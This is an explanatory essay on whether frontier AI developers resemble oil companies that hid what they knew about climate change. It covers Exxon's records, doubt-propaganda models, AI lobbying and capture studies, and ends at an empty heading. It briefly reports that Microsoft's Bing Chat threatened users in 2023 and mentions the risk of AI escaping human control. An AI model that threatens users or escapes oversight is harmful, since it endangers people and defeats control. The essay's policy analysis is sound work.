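# Are AI companies like the oil companies that knew about climate change?

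## What oil companies knew about climate change and what they told the public

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the history of energy policy among other cases, uses "frontier" for the most capable foundation models. These take very large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then serve many different applications. Leading figures at several of these companies have warned that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, including damage from an AI system that escapes human control. Some have also spoken of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

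Critics draw opposite conclusions from these warnings. Some make the oil comparison, saying that AI developers behave as oil companies did over global warming. In their view, developers know of grave risks, understate them in public and obstruct regulation. Others make the inverted comparison, saying that developers overstate grave risks because doing so serves their business. People who make the inverted comparison often fear regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

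The charge against the oil companies is that they privately knew of the danger, contradicted that knowledge in public, obstructed political action, and caused harm through the resulting delay. A company can do some of these things without the others. It may know of a danger and keep quiet without denying it, or it may fight a law openly while admitting the danger that the law addresses. The evidence is very strong on what the companies knew and said, but considerably weaker on how much damage their conduct did.

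### What the industry learned before 1988

Oil executives heard about the greenhouse effect as early as 1959, when the physicist Edward Teller told a gathering of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest US trade association, that carbon dioxide from burning fuel could melt the icecap and flood coastal cities. Teller overstated the danger. He thought a 10% increase in carbon dioxide would be enough, but its concentration has risen by about a third since 1958 without flooding on that scale.

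API then paid for research. In 1968 Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute told it that significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000 and that the damage to the environment could be severe. In a supplement the next year, they projected a carbon dioxide concentration of 370 parts per million for 2000. The measured figure was 369.64. *Decades of Deceit* (Merner, Mulvey and colleagues, 2025) assembles this record for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants the companies to pay for climate damage. It makes the case against the companies, but it links to the key documents, so a sceptical reader can check the quotations.

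From 1979 to 1983, the American Petroleum Institute (API) ran a task force to follow climate research, and nearly every major oil company operating in the United States took part. On 29 February 1980, the task force met to hear John Laurmann, a climate scientist at Stanford. He projected that if the world kept increasing its use of fossil fuels, it would warm by about 1°C by 2005, which would be barely noticeable; 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences; and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". API sent the minutes and the presentation to the whole task force.

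Exxon, which had the strongest research programme in the industry, learned the same things from its own scientists. James Black told the management committee in 1977 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1 to 3°C, and he wrote the following year that hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. In 1981 another scientist, Roger Cohen, objected when colleagues described the likely effects by 2030 as well short of catastrophic. He thought it distinctly possible that the company's own scenario would later prove catastrophic for a substantial fraction of humanity. In 1982 Marvin Glaser, who managed Exxon's environmental affairs programme, sent fifteen managers a primer marked as not for external distribution. He wrote in it that the Antarctic ice sheet might melt and raise the sea by five metres. In a confidential 1988 report, Shell's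 staff calculated that the company's products accounted for 4% of the world's carbon dioxide from combustion, and warned that by the time warming became detectable it might be too late to stabilise the situation.

The oil companies' knowledge of climate change was less secret than the phrase "Exxon knew" implies. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers described the problem in a public report in 1965, and Frank Ikard, then president of API, relayed their conclusions to the industry's annual meeting that year. The companies understood the subject far better than most voters and politicians, but not before government scientists did. The oil case therefore only partly fits the definition of foreknowledge, meaning a producer's knowledge of a serious harm before the public or regulators have it.

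### From research to public relations

The turning point came in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that he was 99% confident that human-caused warming had begun. *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget* (Supran, 2024) reports that Exxon, which had wound down its main climate research projects some years earlier, planned in 1988 and 1989 to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. It also describes a 1989 strategy memo that advised more emphasis on the costs and political realities of acting. In 1998, a group that included the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon and Chevron planned a campaign and defined victory as getting average citizens and the media to recognise "uncertainties in climate science".

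Oil companies did much of their political work through the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby whose members included BP, Chevron, Exxon, Shell and API. It spent $13 million campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which rich countries were to cut their emissions. In 1995 the coalition's planners chose as main public messages that the science was still uncertain and that jobs and sovereignty would be lost. That same year, coalition members including Mobil wrote an internal primer in which they found the arguments of climate contrarians unconvincing. The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, since a person can reject the contrarians' arguments and still regard the science as uncertain, but the coalition told the public about the uncertainty and not about its members' doubts about the contrarians.

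The State Department later told the coalition that President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because of the coalition's input. This compliment is weak evidence of why Bush rejected it, but it does confirm that the coalition had access. According to Supran, fossil fuel interests spent $2 billion lobbying Congress between 2000 and 2016, including against climate legislation, and outspent environmental groups ten to one.

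Opposing a treaty because it costs too much is ordinary politics, and a company can do it without deceiving anyone. Supran's complaint is that API repeatedly hired the same few consultants to estimate what climate policies would cost, and that they exaggerated the costs and left out the benefits.

### Two studies of what Exxon knew and said

In 2015, after journalists published some of its internal documents, ExxonMobil (the company formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999) accused them of cherry-picking. It posted a set of internal papers and told readers to make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) responded with *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which coded 187 documents for their positions on whether climate change was real and human-caused, whether it was serious, and whether it could be solved. One author coded every document, and both coded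 a random sample of 36 as a check, agreeing on the overall position in 89% of cases. The most public documents were advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces) in *The New York Times*.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Of those, acknowledged it without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
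| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. Mobil told readers in one from 1997 that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". The scientific papers typically had tens to hundreds of readers, by the authors' estimate, while the advertorials had millions.

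Popular accounts of the 80% figure for internal documents tend to leave out that Supran and Oreskes did not count doubt against the company if it was reasonable when written. They excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts about the human role up to 1995, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, settled each point in those years. Without that allowance, 11 of 18 internal documents count as mixed, three as acknowledgement and four as doubt. Glaser's 1982 primer is typical of the mixture. He told managers that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, but also gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Exxon had a good forecast that was honest about its uncertainty, but the advertorials included only the uncertainty.

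*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tests the accuracy of 16 temperature projections found in 12 documents, seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, that company scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of the 16 came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. The paper compares the warming in each projection with the warming that thermometers later recorded, and counts a projection as accurate if the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

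Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some were high and low variants from a single graph, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 passed, or 83%. A second test allowed for the difference between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels, and 75% passed it by either way of counting. The 63 to 83% range in most summaries is therefore the share of projections that later warming was consistent with, not a measure of how close each projection came.

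A skill score measures how closely a projection matched observed temperatures, with 100% meaning perfect agreement and zero meaning no better than a guess that temperatures would stay the same. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 or 75%, depending on the test. Eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. Company scientists expected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the independent models. They also expected the human influence to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced in 1995 that it had been detected.

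Some of the public statements look very bad beside those results. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. In 1982, Exxon's scientists had estimated the difference at 1.3°C.

### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed research and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes agree with the company on this. They conclude that it contributed to climate science and that its internal documents kept up with the science, but they accuse it of misleading people who do not read journals.

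Swarup (2020), an ExxonMobil vice president, gave a more technical answer in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. He objected that the study covered less than 3% of the company's advertorials in the newspaper and that it conflated two separate corporations. The sampling objection is weak because, as Supran and Oreskes (2020) point out in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, most of the advertorials dealt with other subjects and at most 4% took any position on climate change. They then analysed 1,448 advertisements and reached the same conclusion with more confidence.

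The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies is stronger. The memos by Black, Cohen and Glaser were Exxon's, while the advertorials that ran before the merger were largely Mobil's, and a company cannot contradict what only its rival knew. But each company's public statements can also be compared with what its own staff knew. Mobil's staff wrote a status report on the greenhouse effect in 1983 that mentioned possible warming of 3 to 6°F and possible restrictions on fossil fuels. Exxon published a pamphlet in 1996 that called the effect of fossil fuels on the climate an "unproven theory".

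ExxonMobil has also attacked the motives of the researchers, both of whom have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their 2017 study, and ExxonMobil paid for the critical review that Swarup cited. The researchers say Swarup disputed none of their findings about the 187 documents. As late as 2021, the chief executive, Darren Woods, told a congressional committee that the company's public statements had always been consistent with the scientific consensus, a claim that is hard to reconcile with either study's findings.

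### What the delay cost

Harm is harder to establish. Merner and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Shaina Sadai's team estimated that the world would now be 0.18 to 0.23°C cooler, and the sea 0.7 to 1.2 inches lower, if the large fossil fuel producers had begun to cut emissions in 1950 or 1990. These estimates don't show how much earlier the cuts would have come if the companies had been candid. Cuts were also delayed by cheap fuel, voters who disliked paying more for it, and governments that waited for one another.

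The same difficulty arises with tobacco, where the method of selling doubt began. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of six US tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed to counter the findings with research of their own. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The companies' own researchers had already linked smoking to disease. An industry's deliberate effort to make well-supported evidence of harm look uncertain is called manufactured doubt. But doctors and legislators smoked too, and the industry gave generously to politicians, so regulation might have come slowly even without this campaign.

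### How true results can mislead a careful reader

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) used a computer model to try to isolate the effect of the propaganda. The model centres on selective sharing, in which a propagandist passes on only the genuine results that favour the industry, without inventing or funding any of them.

A small example with the same arithmetic shows why this works. An old treatment succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and a reader who starts undecided wants to know which. The true rate is 60%. Ten teams each try the new treatment on five patients, and it succeeds in 30 of the 50. By chance, one team sees five successes, two see four, four see three, two see two and one sees one. Three of the ten teams have therefore published honest studies in which the better treatment looks worse.

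The reader applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. The odds that the new treatment is better rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, with each success and fall by the same factor with each failure.

| What reaches the reader | Successes | Failures | Resulting belief that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 30 | 20 | 98% |
| The three unfavourable studies only | 5 | 10 | 12% |
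| Those three, plus two average studies direct from the scientists | 11 | 14 | 23% |
| All ten direct, with the three unfavourable ones repeated | 35 | 30 | 88% |

Every study in the table is real, and the reader's only reasoning error is counting repeated results twice in the last case. Yet a legislator who knows two scientists and also reads the industry's mailings ends up fairly sure of something false. She would have to hear from six average teams to think the truth more likely than not. Larger studies would also protect her, because a single trial with all 50 patients would support the wrong conclusion only about 6% of the time, and the propagandist would usually have nothing to send.

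The full model repeats such rounds many times. The scientists learn from one another, and the policymakers start out sceptical of the better option. Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. On average, each round multiplies a policymaker's belief in the truth by two factors, one above 1 for the scientists and one below 1 for the propagandist. When the propagandist's effect is stronger, policymakers drift towards certainty in the false view while every scientist converges on the true one, and a long scientific debate makes this worse. Policymakers do better when they consult more scientists, when studies are large and when the true effect is big. Adding scientists whom they do not consult can do harm, because more studies give the propagandist more results that are misleading by chance to pass on.

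The paper also models an industry that runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. This strategy also works, especially when the industry splits its budget into many tiny studies, but passing on other people's results is cheaper and often more effective. The paper acknowledges that a model cannot prove that tobacco propaganda delayed regulation. But the model makes the historians' case more credible by showing that the propaganda could have had that effect on people who reason well.

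At least one ExxonMobil advertorial fits the pattern closely. In 2000 the company printed oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin's genuine reconstruction of past sea-surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to suggest that recent warming might be natural. Keigwin called this use of his data "very misleading", since the temperature of one part of the Atlantic is weak evidence about the whole planet. Other, cruder advertorials simply asserted that the science was unsettled, which the model does not cover.

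Doubt can also spread without anyone intending it. In a variant of the model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reports one result for each side. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and reporting both sides equally never helped them. Public confusion therefore does not prove that an industry set out to cause it. In the oil case, the proof of intent comes from the planning papers of 1988, 1989 and 1998.

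## The case that AI companies are behaving like oil companies

Critics who liken AI developers to oil companies have mostly had to argue without planning papers of that kind. They accuse developers of hiding what they know about the dangers of their models, lobbying against rules that the developers' own warnings seem to justify, and shaping the research and public debate on which regulation depends. Critics often treat these three accusations as one, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

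### A forecast from 2018

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, drew the comparison when AI companies still faced little regulation they might want to oppose. In 2018 he wrote two papers on the public debate about superintelligence, AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects. The institute's *October Newsletter* that year set out the parallel: AI and global warming both pose global catastrophic risks, and highly profitable industries do much to drive both.

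In the first paper, Baum examined doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. People may question superintelligence to understand it better, or to protect an industry from regulation or a research field from losing its funding. Baum found small hints of politically motivated doubt and, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect. He also thought that such doubt could outlast doubt about climate change. A simple laboratory experiment can show how carbon dioxide traps heat, but nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, and many of the experts best placed to judge the danger would be the ones building it.

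In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum warned that companies might fund deliberate falsehoods on a large scale, given the profits at stake, but again he saw only hints that any AI company had started. His clearest example of a false statement came from someone outside the industry, the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects), but a survey had counted 45 such projects.

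Regulation did become a serious prospect, most visibly with California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the heads of several leading developers said the danger was real instead of denying it. Baum had allowed for this too, since a company might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their small environmental good deeds. This makes the theory too flexible, because a company can confirm it by either denying the risk or admitting it. What a company discloses and which binding rules it accepts are better evidence of its motives than how worried it sounds.

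### What staff say the companies keep to themselves

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI developers accused AI companies of secrecy in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, by TIME's count. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

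The signatories wrote that the companies had themselves acknowledged risks ranging from entrenched inequality to losing control of AI systems, which might result in human extinction. But they objected that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

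Employees could do little to fill the gap. They had signed broad confidentiality agreements, and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried employees. According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter followed the revelation that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The signatories asked companies to drop any agreement that forbade criticism over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risk after other channels had failed.

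The letter gives no example of a danger that a company had hidden. Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern University, complained that the letter dwelt on legal protections and neglected the substantial problems with AI. The letter is evidence that insiders believed the companies knew more than they told the public, but it doesn't show what the companies left out. People bound by confidentiality would probably have written much the same letter whether the undisclosed information was alarming or dull.

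The incentive to keep quiet is easier to document. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, threatened some users soon after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down at all. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost partly because of its internal communications about risk, and a legal guide which warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company. Exxon's scientists wrote candid memos in the 1970s and 1980s that later embarrassed the company. A company that has learned from this might leave no such memos, so their absence would not clear it.

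AI companies may also have more control over the evidence than oil companies did. Anyone with the right instruments could measure carbon dioxide without Exxon's permission. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) ask readers to imagine that only oil and gas companies had held the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and that they had good legal reasons to keep it private. They say this is roughly the position of technology companies, which routinely collect data on their users and usually require staff to get approval before publishing.

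Bak-Coleman and colleagues take their examples of buried findings mostly from social media. One is Meta's internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health, described in documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also overstate the oil parallel when they write that Exxon chose not to disclose its climate findings, since its scientists had published many of them in journals.

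Frontier developers have also published some findings that look bad for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 study that drew on the history of energy policy, relies heavily on the companies' own documents to describe how the risks have grown. In it, Bommasani and colleagues note that OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Mobil's advertorials contained nothing comparable. The accusation of hidden knowledge is therefore stronger as a claim about details that outsiders cannot check than as a claim that the companies deny the danger.

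### Warnings, lobbying and the demand for more evidence

Critics can accuse AI companies of contradictory lobbying without showing that they hid anything. If a developer says that its product might cause a catastrophe and then fights a law meant to prevent one, critics infer that it either doesn't believe the warning or puts its business first. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes a milder claim, that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that special corporate structures would not be enough to overcome them.

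A developer can answer that it takes the danger seriously but thinks the law is bad. Casper and colleagues weaken that answer for a large class of laws. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Uncertainty about a risk can be a fair reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence.

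They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by an independent party, whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States had fully adopted only one at the national level, a government institute to study AI.

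One objection is that such rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. A company that already assesses its models can hardly say that having to report the results would ruin it. A more serious objection is that disclosure leads to lawsuits and stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that information leads to stricter rules only if it persuades policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes. This is a good argument for legislators, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects legislators or juries to misread what it discloses. Such a company could oppose a disclosure law while sincerely believing its own warnings.

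In the paper's best-known passage, Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook". They argue that in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and told the public that there was not yet enough evidence to act. They then print three quotations without attribution and ask the reader to guess which concern AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third, about AI, is from a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to the bill's emphasis on "hypothetical risks".

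The similarity between the three statements proves little, because asking for more evidence is unreasonable only when the evidence is already in. The doctor spoke a year after the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer. In 2024 nobody had seen an AI system cause mass casualties, and experts disagreed about whether one would. Lofgren is also a legislator, not a company. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as a single camp. They argue more convincingly that some disasters give no gradual warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings they had received partly because of that record.

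They also found a conflict of interest in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name them.

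Some of the 17 later worked on the California report. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, was a lead writer. Fei-Fei Li co-led the project and Percy Liang advised it; both were among the five with undisclosed ties. The report recommended several of the measures on Casper and colleagues' list, including third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. People who wanted only to stall would have had little reason to recommend these, although a shrewd industry would also choose disclosure rules if it had to accept some regulation.

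### Who pays for the research

Tobacco companies funded science that served their interests. By 1986 their research council had spent more than $130 million on research that led to nearly 2,600 papers, most of them on subjects other than the effects of tobacco on health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares this history with how large technology companies fund research on AI ethics. At least two of these companies were top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year from 2015. All but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at such a company. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured four heads of AI from big banks.

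Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money distorts research whatever its purpose. They do not claim that the companies set out to corrupt anyone. Lawsuits had exposed tobacco companies' intentions by forcing the release of their documents, but nothing similar had happened to technology companies when they wrote. Google used the same reasoning about funding when it dismissed a critical campaign group's work on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, paid for it.

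Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how the distortion can happen without fraud. Cailin O'Connor, the second author, also helped build the model of tobacco propaganda in which a lobbyist passes on only genuine studies, but this paper focuses on what companies do before a study exists. A company can fund scientists who already favour methods that tend to find no harm, without interfering in their work. Their careers prosper, they become editors and reviewers, and their methods spread. A company can also pay for sound research into other causes of a problem, as Coca-Cola did when it funded work on exercise and obesity.

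Their most telling example concerns statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In one study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers relaxed that limit to 10%. But when Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election, they corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, which makes a chance finding less likely but a real one easier to miss. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The probability of chance alone producing a result at least that large was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the corrected result was not significant. It would have been significant under the 10% limit that Meta had used when testing for a benefit. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but it is wrong to be stricter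 about harms than about benefits.

It is uncertain how far this applies to catastrophic risk. Most of the evidence is about social media, where the companies control access to the data. By contrast, outside researchers can query commercial AI models directly, and can examine some models in full because their developers release them. Industry funding has not kept out criticism, either. Large technology companies have long sponsored FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, yet the most sweeping recent attack on them, a 2026 study of regulatory capture, appeared there.

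### What California took from oil and tobacco

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It takes no position on any bill. Its tobacco case is partly about how weak early laws can block stronger ones. In 1966 cigarette packets began to carry a one-line federal warning that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that wording and against stronger versions, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The weaker federal rules then preempted, or overrode, the states' attempts to go further. Secrecy also cost the companies money. Under a 1998 settlement with the states, they had to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

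Bommasani and colleagues argue from the oil industry's history that governments should trust industry's expertise but have someone else verify its claims. They cite a 1980 booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, in which the American Petroleum Institute played down climate risk and misrepresented what scientists thought. Only months earlier, the institute's own task force had heard John Laurmann warn of catastrophic warming. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that third-party risk assessment could have given policymakers better evidence and rewarded the more responsible companies.

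They get some of the oil history wrong. They call the companies' internal evidence conclusive, which Exxon's cautious 1982 primer contradicts. They also repeat the common mistake of reading the 63 to 83% figure as a measure of accuracy.

Oil is also a weak example for their main recommendation, third-party assessment, because independent scientists assessed the climate risk about as well as Exxon did and the companies obstructed policy anyway. Third-party assessment would add more in AI, because outsiders know less about the most advanced models than climate scientists knew about carbon dioxide. The tobacco chapter includes the necessary warning that transparency is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available.

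The report argues that outside assessors of AI are more numerous than a developer's own, come from more varied backgrounds and are independent of the company. But many companies' terms of service forbid the tests they need to run, and a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection, which the report also supports. The report cites an index that scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

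Bommasani and colleagues write that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the oil and tobacco companies, or that AI will follow the same course. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published frameworks that name the thresholds at which they would take safety measures. It is too early to know whether the companies will live up to these declarations. Citing the report as an official finding that AI companies behave like Exxon is a misuse of it. Its case for outside checks depends only on the weaker premise that companies with a financial stake should not be the sole judges of their own products.

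### A count of capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to document the industry's influence. Informed by earlier work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, it lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation. Four involve direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations. Three are conflicts of interest, such as people moving between jobs in government and industry. Four use market power, for example to set technical standards, and six are ways of evading the law, from ignoring it to punishing whistleblowers. The remaining ten shape knowledge and public debate. The companies covered include Apple, Amazon and Nvidia as well as the frontier developers.

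They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. To check that the list worked, they used 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. They sampled these 75 from 181 relevant Reuters articles, which they had narrowed down from 24,629 search results.

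| | Articles shared by researchers | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the narrative that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with the narrative of red tape | 28% | 11% |
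| Articles with the narrative of competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

The results in each column depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Researchers who worry about capture had shared the first set, which mentions lobbying over ten times as often as the Reuters sample. That sample is the better guide to ordinary coverage, and Birhane and colleagues found no capture in 11 of its 75 articles. Across both sets, the mechanisms they recorded most often were attempts to shape debate and ways of evading existing law on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Forty-nine articles contained a narrative that served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by red tape (15), the national interest, and competitiveness (12).

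The labels depend heavily on judgement. Two members of the team read each of the 100 articles separately. Before discussing them, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a recognised method, but another team might well arrive at a different total.

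Birhane and colleagues also say that they do not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. A count of newspaper reports of lobbying, lawbreaking and hype shows what companies and governments did, but not whether this led to capture. To establish that, a researcher would have to look at what regulators decided.

The study's evidence for the oil comparison is mixed. Its list includes "undermining risks/harms", which covers companies that hide or minimise the damage their products might do, as the oil companies did. It also includes "hyping technologies", which covers companies that promote AI's abilities based on speculation, and this is close to the accusation in the inverted comparison. The narratives fit the oil comparison better, because they are mostly arguments for less regulation and none of the 11 that the paper describes is a warning of catastrophe. But the readers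 were recording arguments that served to excuse capture, in articles that were often about subjects like copyright or competition, so they could easily have missed a company that used such warnings to win rules in its own favour.

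## The case that warnings of extinction serve the companies

Most industries play down the dangers of what they sell, but the leaders of AI companies often talk about disaster. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that the company's next models would be "sobering for everybody". Nine days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, tells readers to treat such talk as a "misdirection play", meant to hold off government oversight and hide the companies' reluctance to regulate themselves.

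Critics who agree with Barrett disagree about what the companies gain. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), rejects the accusation but separates three versions of it. The hype claim is that warnings of danger advertise the product, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help run a business. The moat claim is that the warnings justify rules that protect established companies because rivals find them harder to meet. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction takes up time and newspaper space that would otherwise go to present harms, meaning those already documented, such as fraud, discrimination or injury to chatbot users. Any of these can be true without the others, since a warning might, for example, impress investors without affecting any law.

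| Claim | What one would expect if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Warnings stress the product's power, omit details that make it look weaker, and bring in customers or investment | Companies publicise dull or embarrassing defects just as readily, or give up sales because of the danger |
| Moat | The companies that warn most support costly binding rules, such as licences, and oppose exemptions for small firms and open models | They fight such rules, or support rules that burden only themselves |
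| Distraction | Companies raise distant dangers when lawmakers turn to present harms, and laws against present harms then stall or weaken | Attention to both kinds of harm rises together, and the same lawmakers act on both |

The accusation is strongest when it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Barrett cites the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks the chief executives sincerely believe that superintelligence is close, that only people like them understand the danger, and that even they might lose control. Newport also thinks these beliefs are convenient because they relieve the executives of responsibility for the damage their products do. If a sincere warning also brings in money, a company has good reason to keep repeating it.

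Alexander's best evidence counts only against a cruder version of the argument, that the companies made the danger up. Amodei was already debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the companies' warnings go far beyond what the field believes, though it doesn't show whether the companies profit from those warnings.

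### Danger as advertising

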